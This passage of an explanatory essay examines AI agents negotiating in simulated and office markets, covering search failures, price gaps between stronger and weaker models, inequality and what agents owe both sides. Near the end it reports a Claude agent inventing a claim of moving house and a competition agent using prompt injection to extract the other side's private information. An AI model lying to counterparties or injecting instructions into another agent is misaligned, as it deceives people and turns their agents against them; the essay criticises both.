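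In the office markets, the agents knew too little about their owners. They can also know too little about what is for sale. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions and pays for one of the orders they propose. Its score is

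utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of what the customer asked for. If the dish costs $11 on average, it is worth $22 to the customer, so buying it for $10 at the right restaurant earns $12. Buying it for $9 at a restaurant with no live music loses $9, although it's a dollar cheaper.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than simply choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. But when the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

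Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini contacted all of them but got no better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses filled the agents' working memory and led to poor early offers. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. A business that knows this should invest in faster replies rather than lower prices. A faster agent would be enough to exploit the predictability of the customers' agents.

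These were 2025 models in an artificial market, so the exact losses may not apply to newer ones. But the scoring rule shows that a mistaken purchase can cost much more than a bad price. In Project Deal, an Opus buyer saved about $2.45 per item, and the average item cost $20.05. If one purchase in eight is useless to its owner, like a second identical snowboard, the loss cancels the savings from better bargaining on all eight.

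Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations in which agents represent both consumers and merchants. Anthropic notes that they too found that model size affects negotiating ability. They also reported that agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. A weak agent can therefore harm its owner even when the other side does not try to take advantage.

### Were the stronger agents exploiting the weaker ones?

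Nash's solution gives a benchmark price for judging whether the stronger agents exploited the weaker ones. If both sides value money in proportion to its amount, that price is halfway between the lowest the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Suppose Rowan would have paid $100 for the bicycle. The halfway price is then at least $50, however little the seller would accept, so a seller who got $38 received less than half of the surplus. The $65 price would be halfway if the seller's minimum was $30. But Rowan's agent had offered up to $100 for "the right ride", and Rowan may have valued a broken bicycle at much less.

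A different benchmark doesn't require the parties' private limits. It is the price that two equally capable agents would agree on for the same item. Adding up Anthropic's two price estimates gives the following:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Estimated price compared with two Opus agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | the same |
| Haiku | Haiku | $0.23 lower |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.45 higher |
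| Haiku | Opus | $2.68 lower |

Equal pairs agree on almost the same price whether both agents are strong or both are weak. In an unequal pair, the stronger agent gets a price about $2.50 better than that, a difference of an eighth of the average price. Measured against equal pairs, this gain is mild exploitation, because it comes from the other agent's weakness. Exploitation in this sense doesn't require bad intentions or tricks. When selling the ruby, for example, Opus first asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let the buyer talk it down to $35. Their first asking prices were already $20 apart, which is two thirds of the final $30 difference.

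The same reasoning doesn't apply to the extra deals that Opus made. If it found a buyer for something that would otherwise have gone unsold, the buyer and seller both gained and nobody lost.

The table also implies that paying for better agents can become an arms race. Suppose Opus costs its user $1 more per deal than Haiku. Whatever the other side uses, a seller who upgrades gains $2.68 and a buyer who upgrades saves $2.45, so the upgrade is worth the extra dollar to each. But if both upgrade, the price ends up almost where it started, and both are worse off because of the added cost. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unless the better agents also find enough additional deals to cover their cost.

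People who can't afford the upgrade would pay more as buyers and receive less as sellers. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its newest personal agents for subscribers to two of its premium plans. Michelle Vaccaro, one of the researchers behind the MIT competition, thinks agents could provide negotiating skills to people who have never been able to afford a representative, but could also widen the gap if mainly the wealthy get the best ones (Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). Both could happen at once, because someone who would otherwise face a company's agent alone may gain from even a weak agent and still do worse than a neighbour with a strong one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also list greater inequality among the risks of agent markets. They consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources, which would make the result depend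 less on who haggles best.

### What an agent owes its owner and the other side

In October 2026, the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to Colliander's account of the article, which relied on people with knowledge of the company's plans, Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome for the other side. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its user. One idea was for users to sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

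A signed document would resemble the mandate in the French Civil Code of 1804. As Clubic explains, the code lets one person give another the power to act in their name, and the representative may do nothing outside that mandate. An AI agent isn't a person, so the law doesn't directly apply. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the legal framework for models that transact on people's behalf did not yet exist. The other side could still learn from the document which promises the owner would stand behind, but it wouldn't help an agent that has misunderstood what its owner likes.

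Checking with the owner can help with that. In the book-swapping example, if both owners had to approve each swap, only the 37% that benefited both would go ahead. But in a market with hundreds of offers, few people would want to spend the time approving each one. A sensible agent might ask only about large purchases, or when it's unsure of its owner's taste. It would have to judge its own uncertainty well enough to know when to ask.

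An agent should also do competent work for its owner. According to Colliander, the Project Swap researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their client. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on their quality, and on how much quality users will give up to save effort. But users can choose good agents only if they can recognise them. Judging by the Project Deal survey, many can't, which strengthens the case for outside testing.

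It is harder to say what an agent owes the other side. The cooperative agents in Project Swap more often took a worse book so that others would get a book. An owner may want that, like the employee who asked for an agent that was "not a haggler". Without such a request, the agent is giving away something that belongs to its owner, who might reasonably object. It would be fairest to let owners decide how much to give away, and to tell them when the agent's maker has set a default.

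An agent's honesty shouldn't depend on its owner's wishes in the same way. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, a Claude agent claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was playing the part of a person chatting online. The claim did no harm, but an agent that invented a rival bid would be cheating the other side, and its owner could be held responsible for the lie.

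In prompt injection, a negotiating agent hides instructions in its messages so that the other model will act against its own user. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in the MIT competition used this tactic to extract private information. An agent should refuse to do this even if its owner asks, because the other owner hasn't agreed to anything when someone else controls their agent. The tactic also explains why Anthropic is considering how suspicious an agent should be of others without becoming "paranoid", as Colliander puts it. Agents need some suspicion to avoid being exploited, but they will miss good deals if they don't trust any messages.

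In the two office markets, one company supplied the agents on both sides. This creates a conflict of interest, as it would for a lawyer who represented both the buyer and the seller of a house. The company can shift money between its own customers by changing how readily the sellers' agents concede, and neither side would see it happen. In July, France's competition authority relayed firms' fears that agents negotiating prices with each other could collude. According to Clubic, it also called for open standards in commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could set the rules of the market alone.
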